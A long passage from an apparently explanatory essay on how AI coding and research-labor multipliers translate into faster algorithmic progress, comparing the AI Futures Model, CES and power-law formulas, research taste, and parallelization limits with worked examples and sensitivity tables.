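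First, the model combines human and AI coding labor. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The company divides its programmers and the compute for AI assistants among the tasks to get the most done. A CES function with ρ = −2 then combines the results across tasks. This gives a parallel multiplier, L, which equals 1 when AI provides no help.

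Second, the model raises L to the parallel exponent λ, about 0.5, which converts it to a serial multiplier.

The third step combines this serial labor with experiment compute C into experiment throughput X, the rate at which the company gets experiments done:

X = (a · (L^λ)^ρ + (1−a) · (C^ζ)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The median ρ is −0.155. The exponent ζ, about 0.65, applies to chips as λ applies to people, so ten times as many chips count as 4.5 times as much compute.

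Fourth, research effort is throughput multiplied by taste:

R = T · X

Here T is the company's average research taste, set to 1 for a median researcher. The last step is the Jones equation, with an idea difficulty β of about 0.32 in the median case:

dS/dt = R · S^(1−β)

To get a progress multiplier, we compare research effort with and without AI at the same moment. Algorithmic efficiency S is the same on both sides, so it cancels. If experiment compute is also the same, ζ no longer matters, and the formula is

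progress multiplier = (gain in taste) × (a · L^(λρ) + 1 − a)^(1/ρ)

### A worked example

The calculation needs a value for a, the weight on coding labor. Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labor would speed up progress by something like 15x. Setting the CES ceiling, (1−a)^(1/ρ), equal to 15 with ρ = −0.155 gives a ≈ 0.34.

Now suppose that AI is worth having four times as many programmers and leaves taste unchanged. The serial equivalent is 4^0.5 = 2, and

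(0.34 · 2^(−0.155) + 0.66)^(−1/0.155) ≈ 1.26

So algorithms improve 26 percent faster. Other coding multipliers give:

| Parallel coding multiplier | Serial equivalent | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.10x |
| 4 | 2 | 1.26x |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.6x |
| 100 | 10 | 2.0x |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.5x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 15x |

The first row checks the value of a, which rests on an offhand remark. At the start of 2026, the project's median estimate was that AI was worth having 1.8 times as many software engineers. In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland said his median parameters gave a current progress multiplier of 1.1x, which matches the first row. *AI 2027* had forecast a multiplier of 1.5x for early 2026.

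The 15x limit matters little in practice, because the progress multiplier approaches it extremely slowly when ρ is so close to zero. Even ten thousand times as many programmers give only 3.5x.

Greenblatt gets 2.15x from a multiplier of 4, but his multiplier is serial and applies to everything researchers do. A serial coding multiplier of 4 gives about 1.56x in the AI Futures Model. Most of the remaining difference could be because faster coding doesn't help people think about which experiments to run.

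The new equations agree better with *AI 2027* at the superhuman coder milestone than in the period before it, when coding is not yet fully automated. A superhuman coder's advantage in speed and numbers is equivalent to a serial multiplier of about 164, the same as in Forethought's interviews. The formula converts this to a progress multiplier of 3.8x, not far below the 5x in *AI 2027*.

Lifland is very unsure about the limit. According to Kwa, the 90 percent interval for progress with unlimited coding labor runs from 2.0x to 201x. If ρ stays at −0.155, these two values correspond to labor weights of 0.10 and 0.56. With those weights, a parallel coding multiplier of 4 gives progress of 1.07x and 1.46x, respectively. Progress is therefore much less uncertain at the coding multipliers that companies might have today than it is at the limit.

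### Why better taste does not level off

Extra coding labor has a capped effect under CES because it increases only one of the two terms in the throughput formula. In the model, taste multiplies the whole formula, so progress speeds up in proportion to taste for as long as taste can improve. Researchers with five times better taste learn five times as much from the same experiments, as if they had run five times as many.

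The model treats taste among human researchers as roughly bell-shaped on a log scale. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. As AI improves, it takes over from the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average of the result. This makes the gain small at first. By my calculation from these figures,

 an AI with the taste of a median researcher raises the company's average by about 12 percent, while an AI as good as the 99.9th percentile raises it 3.4-fold. The second gain is about as large as the gain from ten thousand times as many programmers.

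In the worked example, an AI with median taste would increase the progress multiplier from 1.26x to 1.41x. To get the same result from coding alone, the coding multiplier would have to rise from 4 to about 8.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also appealed to taste in replying to critics of *AI 2027*. The critics argued that if a task takes 10 percent of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can become at most ten times as fast. This is the 1/(1−f) formula with f at 90 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the limit applies only if researchers keep doing the same work. Even if running experiments takes half of everyone's time and AI doesn't help with it, progress can still more than double if AI chooses experiments that are each worth three times as much.

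The reply is sound, but it leaves open how much better the choice of experiments can get. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that the most intelligent possible AI could be at least 1,000 times better at choosing experiments than the best humans. They argue that ability doesn't seem to level off among top researchers, and that it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were close to the maximum. These arguments give some reason to expect that AI can exceed the human range, but they don't do much to establish whether it can do so by a factor of 3 or 1,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their reasoning on this point highly speculative.

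### Objections to the treatment of taste

Kwa questioned whether taste keeps growing exponentially beyond the human range. In the model, an AI about nine standard deviations above the median researcher has ideas 50 times as good, which can't be checked because nobody has seen such a researcher. The developers replied that the full model includes limits that slow this growth. They also cited a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that taste increases by about the same percentage per standard deviation in the upper part of the human range as across the whole range. The survey supports exponential growth within the human range but isn't evidence about taste beyond it.

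He also doubted that a company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste, since a few of the best researchers set the direction for everyone else. If so, the company already benefits from its best people's taste, and AI that replaces weaker researchers adds less than the model predicts. The developers had planned to replace the average but ran out of time.

One commenter in the same discussion made a more basic criticism, arguing that taste is a set of rules of thumb researchers learn from experiments, rather than a general ability. On this view, the rules become outdated as research moves on to larger models and new methods, so researchers need a steady supply of new experiments to keep their taste. Reading every textbook would help an AI at the start but wouldn't keep its taste up to date.

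If this is right, a shortage of experiment compute limits taste as well as coding, and the two factors in R = T · X aren't independent. The model instead makes AI's taste depend on effective compute, so AI could keep getting better at choosing experiments even if the company ran few of them. How much this matters depends on how quickly old lessons stop applying, which nobody has measured. But the same argument also implies a larger role for coding, because people who can run more experiments learn taste faster.

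### What the parameters rest on

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's parameters come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The conversion from coding to progress depends mostly on the guesses. Its main inputs are answers to hypothetical questions, such as how much progress would slow with a tenth of the experiment compute or speed up with unlimited coding labor. With the values in the worked example, a tenth of the compute reduces progress to 36 percent of its former rate. That is close to the 40 percent in *AI 2027*, which was adjusted down from six people's answers.

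The estimate of how much taste varies among researchers comes mainly from surveys. To estimate how fast AI's taste improves, the project used historical data on how quickly AI moved through the range of human performance in other fields. However, choosing research experiments may not resemble the work in those fields.

Some limitations come from the structure of the model. It divides chips among training, experiments and AI assistants in fixed proportions, whereas a real company would shift them to wherever they were most useful. When Kwa asked why, a developer answered that the best split was unclear because it depends on when the company wants to finish its next AI model. Like Davidson, Lifland notes that a company could move to research that needs less compute, which would raise the multiplier. Kokotajlo wants to look more closely at delays that extra chips can't remove, and accounting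 for those delays would lower the multiplier.

### Changes in 2026

The original version used METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, to predict when AI would automate coding. Kwa of METR objected that the assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last could move the date of full automation from 2028 to 2049. This assumption affects when a company reaches a given coding multiplier, but not how that multiplier converts into progress.

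The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) kept this method. It moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the two expected. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

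In August 2026 the project made the coding multiplier the preferred basis for its forecasts. Kokotajlo's median estimates for the three parameters of a simplified version are a current multiplier of 2, a doubling time of five months for the multiplier minus 1, and a multiplier of 20 for an Automated Coder. The multiplier minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Under the worked example's formula, raising the coding multiplier from 2 to 20 increases the algorithmic progress multiplier from 1.12 to 1.6, and better taste would increase it further.

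The new basis makes the forecast easier to interpret, because a multiplier of 20 is clearer than a time horizon of several years, but it isn't easier to measure. Lifland told AXRP that he had hoped to rely on controlled studies of the coding multiplier, but that these have become difficult to run because people no longer want to work without AI. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgment. It lies between the gains of 4 to 20 percent found in a METR trial, which probably underestimated them, and the 4x in Anthropic's staff survey.

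The August version also accounts for the time it takes to train a new model. In the earlier version, a better algorithm immediately made the company's AI more capable, which immediately sped up research. In practice, a company has to finish a training run before its AI assistants benefit from most discoveries. Including this delay slows the growth of the progress multiplier and makes very fast takeoffs less likely, though it doesn't change the multiplier at a given moment.

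Lifland revised his estimates for taste in the other direction, after early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested that AI's taste was improving faster than he had assumed. He raised his estimates of its rate of improvement by about a tenth and of the gap between median and top researchers from 3.7x to 4x.

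## How much the progress multiplier changes with each parameter

The models described so far disagree partly because each starts from a different labor multiplier, so the table below uses the same multipliers in every formula. Experiment compute is fixed, and each figure is how many times as fast algorithms improve at first, before ideas become harder to find.

| Formula | Multiplier treated as | 2x | 4x | 10x | 100x |
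|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute only | Either | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AI Futures Model, coding only | Parallel | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| METR, α = 0.21 | Parallel | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| CES, equal weights, ρ = −1 | Serial | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| CES, equal weights, ρ = −0.4 | Serial | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| CES, equal weights, ρ = −0.2 | Serial | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
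| Power law, a = 0.3 | Serial | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Power law, a = 0.5 | Serial | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| Power law, a = 0.55 (Greenblatt) | Serial | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| Power law, a = 0.7 | Serial | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 25.1 |
| Davidson, λ = 2/3 | Parallel | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 21.5 |

Davidson's row is too high because it leaves out the limit that experiments place on progress. The AI Futures row covers only coding and assumes that AI doesn't improve research taste. GATE isn't in the table because its input is dollars rather than labor.

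The row of ones comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. The paper makes this assumption mainly because it is plausible and simplifies the link between compute growth and the forecast. The row is therefore a limiting case, not an estimate of how much labor contributes to algorithmic progress.

Apart from that row, a multiplier of 2 gives between 1.1x and 1.6x, and a multiplier of 100 gives between 2x and 25x, so it matters which column real companies are in. Kokotajlo put the coding multiplier at 2 today and 20 once AI fully automates coding. For full automation, the AI Futures Project's full model gives 32 in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). These are parallel multipliers, and at a parallel exponent of 0.5, multipliers of 20 to 32 are equivalent to everyone coding 4.5 to 5.7 times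 as fast. So in the serial rows, even fully automated coding belongs between the 4x and 10x columns. The last column describes a more extreme case, such as the company in Forethought's interviews, where 30 fast AI copies replace each employee.

### One row worked through

The row for ρ = −0.4 with equal weights uses the formula

progress multiplier = (0.5 · m^(−0.4) + 0.5)^(−2.5)

where m is the labor multiplier and −2.5 is 1/ρ. Each result takes three steps:

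| Labor multiplier m | m^(−0.4) | Average with 1 | Average raised to −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.758 | 0.879 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0.574 | 0.787 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 0.398 | 0.699 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 0.158 | 0.579 | 3.92 |

As labor increases, the progress multiplier approaches its ceiling of 5.7x for this value of ρ. Increasing labor from 10x to 100x makes progress 1.6 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times under a power law with the same weights.

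### Changing the labor exponent

With a labor multiplier of 4, the power law gives a progress multiplier of 1.5, 2.1 or 2.6 for labor exponents of 0.3, 0.55 and 0.7, respectively. Raising the exponent by 0.1 increases the progress multiplier by 15 percent when the labor multiplier is 4, by 26 percent when it is 10, and by 58 percent when it is 100.

The gap between progress multipliers of 1.5x and 2.6x is larger than it looks, because the multiplier acts on the exponent of yearly growth. If algorithms would become 3 times as efficient in a year without AI, a speedup lasting the whole year would make them about 5, 11 or 18 times as efficient, depending on which of the three multipliers applies.

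The starting rate in this calculation has to be the rate without AI. Measured rates increasingly include help from AI, so multiplying them by the progress multiplier counts that help twice. The AI Futures Project used to treat the current rate as the rate without AI. It dropped this approximation in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* because AI's effect on the speed of research was no longer negligible.

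### Changing how easily labor replaces compute

With equal weights and four times the labor, someone who expects no compute bottleneck (ρ = 0) gets a progress multiplier of 2.0x, and someone who expects a severe one (ρ = −1) gets 1.6x. The first estimate is only 25% higher than the second, but at 100 times the labor it is 5 times as high.

The reason is that ρ determines only how quickly the labor exponent falls as labor grows, not its value today. For small multipliers, the CES function is close to

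ln(progress multiplier) ≈ a · ln m + ½ · ρ · a(1−a) · (ln m)²

The effect of the labor exponent grows with ln m, while the effect of substitution grows with (ln m)². At m = 4 and ρ = −0.4, with equal weights, the labor term is 0.69 and the substitution term is −0.10. The approximation becomes inaccurate for large multipliers, but by then the substitution term matters about as much as the labor term.

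Changing both parameters together shows the same pattern:

| Labor exponent today | 4x, ρ = 0 | 4x, ρ = −0.4 | 4x, ρ = −1 | 100x, ρ = 0 | 100x, ρ = −0.4 | 100x, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 25.1 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

At a labor multiplier of 4, changing the labor exponent changes the result by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7, while changing ρ changes it by a factor of at most 1.25. At a multiplier of 100, either parameter can change the result several-fold. A forecaster estimating the effect of today's AI tools should therefore work on the labor exponent first, but estimating what millions of AI researchers could do requires knowing both parameters.

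A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected that Davidson had assumed equal weights without argument. The commenter imagined a world with as much compute as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal person. Using the same formula, with equal weights and ρ = −0.4, Bob could conclude that no amount of extra labor would make progress even six times as fast. Yet real AI companies obviously make progress far more than six times as fast as Bob would.

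Davidson answered that equal weights would be wrong in Bob's world, where labor would be so scarce that nobody would pay for more chips. In ours, companies pay top researchers very high salaries and researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input seems to be a hard limit yet. He thought equal weights were roughly right. This seems a fair defense, but it means the formula gives sensible results only if someone has measured the labor exponent at today's mix of inputs. Salaries are a rough guide to the exponent, but the commenters disagreed about them too. One thought they were too low to show that labor was scarce, and another replied that they had since come within a factor of ten of compute spending, at least at Meta.

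Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, 2.58 and about zero, don't narrow the range. With equal weights, 2.58 gives a progress multiplier of 2.3x at a labor multiplier of 4 and 35x at 100, while a value near zero gives no speedup at either. Both estimates are doubtful, but taken at face value, they would make substitution the largest uncertainty even at today's labor multipliers.

### Changing what the multiplier counts

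If "4x" means a staff four times the size and λ is 0.5, the larger staff is equivalent to the original staff working twice as fast. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 then gives about 1.5x progress, compared with 2.1x if "4x" is a serial multiplier, meaning that everyone works four times as fast. A serial multiplier of 4 with a labor exponent of 0.3 also gives about 1.5x, so a 1.5x rate of progress could mean either that extra labor adds little or that researchers are duplicating each other's work.

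A λ below 1 lowers the progress multiplier more when the labor multiplier is larger. With λ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in staff counts as a tenfold increase in speed, and the progress multiplier is 3.5x instead of 12.6x. Forecasters have also used other values of λ, from 0.3 to 2/3, which give progress multipliers between 1.3x and 1.7x at a labor multiplier of 4.

There may also be a point beyond which extra staff add nothing. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory, where each improvement goes through several rounds of identifying, implementing and testing a change. Without a tool such as an accurate simulator of the production line, adding researchers cannot eliminate the time these steps take in sequence. Such a limit might not affect a multiplier of 4 but could make most of a multiplier of 100 worthless.

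Multipliers also differ in how much of the work they cover. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast in early April 2026, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. His formula gives the upper figure if the 1.6x applies to all research labor, since 1.6^0.55 is about 1.3 and two thirds of that gain is about 0.2. The lower figure corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.45 on all labor, which is lower than 1.6 to correct for the work that isn't engineering.

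Later that month, in his post for Redwood Research about Anthropic's survey, he put the multiplier at about 1.75 for engineering and 1.55 for all labor. If AI didn't help with anything except engineering, and the two kinds of work had to stay in fixed proportions, these numbers would imply that engineering takes up a little over four fifths of the staff's time. (AI probably helps somewhat with the rest, in which case engineering's share is smaller.)

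The correction is modest today but would become severe. Suppose AI speeds up exactly four fifths of research labor and leaves the rest unchanged. A multiplier of 4 on the affected part is then worth

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/4) = 2.5

on all labor, which makes algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast instead of 2.1. A multiplier of 100 on the same part is worth only 4.8, and progress is 2.4 times as fast instead of 12.6.

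### Expressing the result as overall AI progress

The gain shrinks again for overall AI progress, which also depends on larger training runs. If algorithms account for a share s of progress and their progress multiplier is p, overall progress is

1 + s · (p − 1)

times as fast. With s at two thirds, the gain above 1 shrinks by a third, so the 12.6x for a serial multiplier of 100 becomes 8.7x.

In Redwood Research's April overview, Greenblatt estimated that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress. He counted larger training runs and spending on data among the other sources. If algorithmic progress were slower, at 3x a year, its share would be 44 percent. For shares between 44 and 80 percent, a research labor multiplier of 4 speeds up overall progress by 1.5x to 1.9x, and a multiplier of 100 by 6.1x to 10.3x.

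Forethought's interviews offer a rough check on the large multipliers, because the researchers interviewed estimated overall progress in a scenario equivalent to a serial multiplier of about 164. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, the power law gives 3.4x, 11x and 24x for exponents of 0.3, 0.55 and 0.7. The CES function with equal weights gives 3.1x at ρ = −0.4 and 1.7x at ρ = −1. Their answers ran from 1.5x to 20x, so they rule out little except the very top of this range and the claim that more labor doesn't speed up progress. Most were between 2.5x and 10x, which fits a low exponent or mild complementarity better than a power law with an exponent of 0.7.

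### When experiment compute grows at the same time

In the power law and the CES function, doubling both inputs doubles research effort. If labor grows by a factor of m and experiment compute by a factor of k, research therefore goes

k · f(m/k)

times as fast, where f is the result for fixed compute. The value of ρ matters only to the extent that labor has outgrown compute.

Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3x a year in the world's AI chips. If a company's experiment compute grows at that rate for a year while its serial labor quadruples, then with equal weights research goes 3.6 times as fast for every ρ from 0 to −1. The ratio of labor to compute has risen by only a fifth, so compute is barely a bottleneck and ρ hardly matters. If labor grows 100-fold instead, research goes 18 times as fast at ρ = 0, 11 times at ρ = −0.4 and 6.4 times at ρ = −1.

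Part of the 3.6x comes from the extra chips, so AI's contribution is the total divided by what those chips would have achieved with the same staff and no AI. Under the power law, the chips alone would have given 1.8x, which leaves 2.0x for AI, the same as with fixed compute. If the inputs are complements, AI contributes more than it does with fixed compute: 2.1x rather than 1.8x at ρ = −0.4, and 2.4x rather than 1.6x at ρ = −1. This is because the company would have had more chips than its staff could use well without AI. But companies also hire, and Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in total staff of 2x to 3x a year at frontier companies. To the extent that hiring keeps pace with chips, the results for fixed compute still describe what AI adds.

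This may explain why Kwa expected the choice of formula to matter only in the fastest of his simulations for METR. In those, AI automates 99 percent of AI research around 2030, and compute per human or AI coder falls well below today's level. In simulations where this automation takes until about 2034, compute per coder stays near today's level.

Experiment compute can also shrink, because AI assistants run on chips that could have run experiments. If a company gave up a fifth of its experiment compute to get a serial multiplier of 4, Greenblatt's formula would give a progress multiplier of 1.9x instead of 2.1x. If it gave up half, the result would be 1.6x. A company that reports a high serial multiplier may have achieved part of it by diverting compute from experiments.

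### Ranking the parameters

The table below starts from Greenblatt's formula with fixed compute and a serial multiplier on all labor, then changes one parameter at a time. The number in brackets is the highest result divided by the lowest. The row for algorithms' share gives overall AI progress, and the other rows give algorithmic progress.

| Parameter | Range | Result at 4x | Result at 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
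| Labor exponent | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.5–2.6 (1.7) | 4.0–25.1 (6.3) |
| Serial or parallel | Parallel with λ = 0.5, or serial | 1.5–2.1 (1.5) | 3.5–12.6 (3.5) |
| Labor covered | Four fifths, or all | 1.7–2.1 (1.3) | 2.4–12.6 (5.3) |
| Algorithms' share of progress | 44 to 80 percent | 1.5–1.9 (1.3) | 6.1–10.3 (1.7) |
| Substitution | ρ from −1 to 0 | 1.7–2.1 (1.3) | 2.2–12.6 (5.7) |

At a labor multiplier of 4, the labor exponent matters most, followed by whether the multiplier is serial or parallel. The other three parameters matter about equally. Settling the serial-or-parallel question with a survey would take less effort than measuring the labor exponent, provided that respondents understand the wording.

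At a labor multiplier of 100, substitution goes from having the smallest effect on the progress multiplier to having the second largest, close behind the labor exponent. The share of labor that AI speeds up is a close third. Above a labor multiplier of about 200, substitution has a larger effect than the labor exponent. With unlimited labor, substitution determines whether progress has a maximum speed.

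This ranking depends on the range allowed for each parameter. Values of ρ from −1 to 0 cover most estimates from the wider economy. Davidson's preferred range of −0.2 to 0 would narrow the results at a labor multiplier of 100 to between 7.5x and 12.6x, a factor of 1.7, and substitution would then matter no more than algorithms' share. Research taste isn't in the ranking because the AI Futures Model doesn't treat it as a form of labor, but it could have a larger effect than anything in the 4x column. In that model, an AI as good as the top researchers at choosing experiments multiplies the rate of progress by 3.4, whatever the labor multiplier.

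The uncertainties also compound. If a multiplier of 4 is parallel with λ = 0.5, the labor exponent is 0.3, and algorithms make up 44 percent of progress, overall AI progress is only 1.1 times as fast. If the multiplier is serial, the exponent is 0.7, and algorithms make up 80 percent, overall progress is 2.3 times as fast. For a multiplier of 100, the same two sets of assumptions give 1.4x and 20x.

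Ranking the parameters by their effect on forecast dates would give quite a different order. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis for METR, idea difficulty and the amount of capability growth needed to automate more tasks delay the automation of AI research most. Neither parameter appears in the conversion at a single moment. An idea difficulty of 0.9, near the top of his range, still gives a date of about 2034, and he finds that both parameters must be high for the date to fall after 2036.

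## How much is lost when researchers work in parallel

The AI Futures Model sets the parallel exponent λ, which discounts adding researchers relative to making them work faster, at about 0.5. Little evidence supports any particular value, and λ may not be constant.

### Why four people aren't one person at four times the speed

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, compares research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A company that builds a second factory, with as many workers and machines as the first, at least doubles its output. But if it adds a second research team, both teams may find the same algorithm, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

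Suppose ten ideas look equally promising and testing one takes a month. If ten people each pick an idea at random, they test about 6.5 different ideas on average. One person working ten times as fast could test all ten in that month and use the early results to decide what to try next.

Researchers can avoid such overlaps by talking to each other, but that takes time. Four people form 6 pairs who may have to keep each other informed, and eight form 28. Some work is also hard to divide. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project in which sixteen AI agents shared a task list, and extra agents stopped helping once the agents ran into the same large bug.

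Some steps in a research project have to wait for earlier results. Suppose a project takes one person twelve months, and three of those months are steps that each depend on the one before. Four people who split the other nine months evenly need 3 + 9/4 = 5.25 months, which is 2.3 times as fast. One person working four times as fast needs only 3 months if the sequential steps are thinking and coding. If they are training runs, she also needs 5.25 months, because working faster doesn't shorten the runs.

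Making researchers faster therefore avoids losses from duplication, coordination and waiting for colleagues, but they still have to wait for experiments. Models already account for slow experiments through the labor exponent a. Ideally, λ would cover only the losses that working faster avoids, since otherwise the delay from experiments is counted twice. Data from real research rarely separate those losses from experiment delays.

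### Where models apply the discount

The AI Futures Model discounts labor before combining it with compute. With N for staff and fixed exponents, the rate of progress is then proportional to

(N^λ)^a · C^(1−a)

Other models combine the inputs first and discount all research effort afterwards:

(N^a · C^(1−a))^λ

The Jones equation takes this second form if R already includes compute. So does the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), where progress depends on cumulative research net of duplication.

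With Greenblatt's a of 0.55 and λ = 0.5, the two versions give these progress multipliers:

| Change at the company | Discount on labor only | Discount on all effort |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the staff | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Four times the experiment compute | 1.9x | 1.4x |
| Four times both | 2.7x | 2.0x |
| Everyone four times as fast | 2.1x | 1.5x |

With extra staff and fixed compute, the order makes no difference because both versions raise N to the power λa. The order matters when compute also grows or when the labor multiplier is serial. In the last row, the second version discounts faster researchers' work for duplication even though they haven't duplicated any, so it suits a serial multiplier only if the modeler exempts that multiplier from the discount.

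There is some reason to discount compute, since experiments run side by side can also overlap. The AI Futures Model gives compute its own exponent, about 0.65. With that exponent in the fixed-exponent formula, quadrupling both inputs gives 2.2x, which is between the two results in the table.

If labor and compute are complements, the result also depends on whether we discount labor before combining it with compute or discount the combined result. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, a hundred times the staff gives 2.4x if the discount comes first and 2.0x if it comes last. However large the staff, the gain can't exceed 5.7x in the first case or 2.4x in the second. A value of λ estimated for one order can therefore be badly wrong for the other.

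### Estimates from economics and software

Economists call losses from parallel work the "stepping on toes" effect. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates of the exponent on research input, which run from 0.10 to 0.85. Porter and Stern alone report values from 0.20 to 0.85, depending on the specification. Several of the other estimates use patents as the output, which are a rough measure of how far a technology has advanced.

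Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared statistical methods for estimating λ and β and applied them to six cases:

| Case | Measure of research input | Estimate of λ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity, 1948–2014 | Researchers | 1.33 | Standard error 0.82 |
| Stockfish chess program | Tests run per day | 0.39 | Standard error 0.08 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.3 to 6.0 |
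| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.5 | 0.3 to 6.7 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | Authors of papers | 2.1 | 0.4 to 11.3 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.3 | 0.2 to 5.8 |

A λ above 1 would mean that researchers make each other more productive, but the high estimates here are weak evidence of that. In the last four cases, the only data was a single figure for average progress. The method started from a very broad range of possible values, centered on 1, and the data narrowed that range only moderately.

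Stockfish is the only case with a reasonably precise λ. Its developers publish the strength of each version, and Erdil and colleagues converted 255 of these measurements into efficiency gains. They measured research input by counting tests on the platform where contributors try out proposed changes. The result implies that running four times as many tests makes the program improve about 1.7 times as fast.

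Epoch AI's GATE model uses roughly this value for human labor, but the estimate is based on the number of tests, not programmers, so it is closer to a discount for running experiments in parallel. If contributors submit more tests whenever they have a promising idea, the estimate also partly reflects the effect of good ideas on the number of tests. Erdil and colleagues couldn't correct for this.

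Studies that measure research by spending can also overstate the losses from running AI researchers in parallel. When a field grows quickly, wages rise and later hires may be less able than earlier ones. Both effects look like losses from parallel work, but neither would occur if a company started more copies of the same AI.

### Why λ is hard to separate from β

In the US data, the research input grew by 5.15 percent a year and productivity by 1.41 percent. Under the Jones equation, steady growth at those rates requires

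λ · 5.15 = β · 1.41

This holds if λ is 1 and β is 3.65, but also if λ is 0.5 and β is 1.83. In the second case, extra researchers help less and ideas get harder to find more slowly. Steady growth determines only the ratio λ/β, which is the return to research r.

Real growth isn't perfectly steady, but its fluctuations provide very little information. The logarithms of research input and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of c multiplies the number of useful observations by 1 − c², which here reduces 67 years of data to about three. The estimate is so imprecise that the data are consistent with a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on US productivity. In Stockfish, by contrast, the number of tests rose and fell while the program kept improving, so λ could be estimated separately.

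The ratio is enough to answer some questions about long-run growth, but not to convert a labor multiplier into a rate of progress. With a labor exponent of 0.55, quadrupling the staff makes progress 2.1 times as fast if λ is 1 and 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.5, even though both values fit the historical trend.

### The judgment behind 0.5

The AI Futures Model's value of about 0.5 is mostly a judgment, which we can examine by asking what trades it implies. At λ = 0.5, a company with 1,000 researchers should be willing to swap them for 100 equally good ones who work 3.2 times as fast. At λ = 0.4, the 100 would have to work only 2.5 times as fast. Both trades seem plausible to me.

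The same exponents are much harder to believe over a wider range. At λ = 0.4, a thousand researchers achieve only as much as one average researcher working 16 times as fast, and at λ = 0.2, only as much as one working 4 times as fast. An exponent near 0.5 may describe the effect of moderately enlarging an existing AI company but not the effect of building it up from a single person.

The effect of this loss on forecasts depends on the other assumptions. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 in Davidson's takeoff model delays full automation by about five years with his best-guess settings, but only by about two with his aggressive ones.

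### Trammell's argument that λ can't be constant

With a constant λ of 0.5, multiplying a company's research staff by a million would speed up research as much as making everyone work a thousand times as fast. If compute were no obstacle, the company would do a month of research in about 43 minutes. Trammell thinks that no number of researchers could achieve this with today's tools, because every field has steps that nobody yet knows how to divide.

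The twelve-month project shows the same pattern. Four people finish it 2.3 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.6. A hundred people finish it 3.9 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.3. No number of people can finish it more than four times as fast, because the sequential steps take three months.

Trammell therefore adds an input that he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets people or AI agents divide work, run it at the same time and put the results together. Simulators that allow many tests at once belong here, and so does software for coordinating teams of agents. In simplified form, the amount of research that a company can use is

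usable research = min(research inputs, parallelization capacity)

Suppose that a company's tools let it use at most 20 times its current staff, and that λ is 0.5 below that limit. The limit makes no difference to a company with four times the staff. With a labor exponent of 0.55, a hundred times the staff would give 3.5x progress without the limit but gives 2.3x with it, and a thousand times the staff gives 2.3x too. (The limit of 20 is invented, and Trammell doesn't estimate one.)

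Because some experiments have to wait for others, this ceiling remains when a company buys more chips, unlike the ceiling created by scarce compute. The company can't avoid the wait by trying everything at once, because there are too many possibilities. Trammell notes that a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter were a single bit.

Better tools raise the limit, so what happens after AI automates research depends on how quickly they improve. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

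- Parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as research inputs grow. The limit never matters, and the standard models are right.
- It improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs. Progress still accelerates without end, but less quickly than the standard models predict.
- It improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

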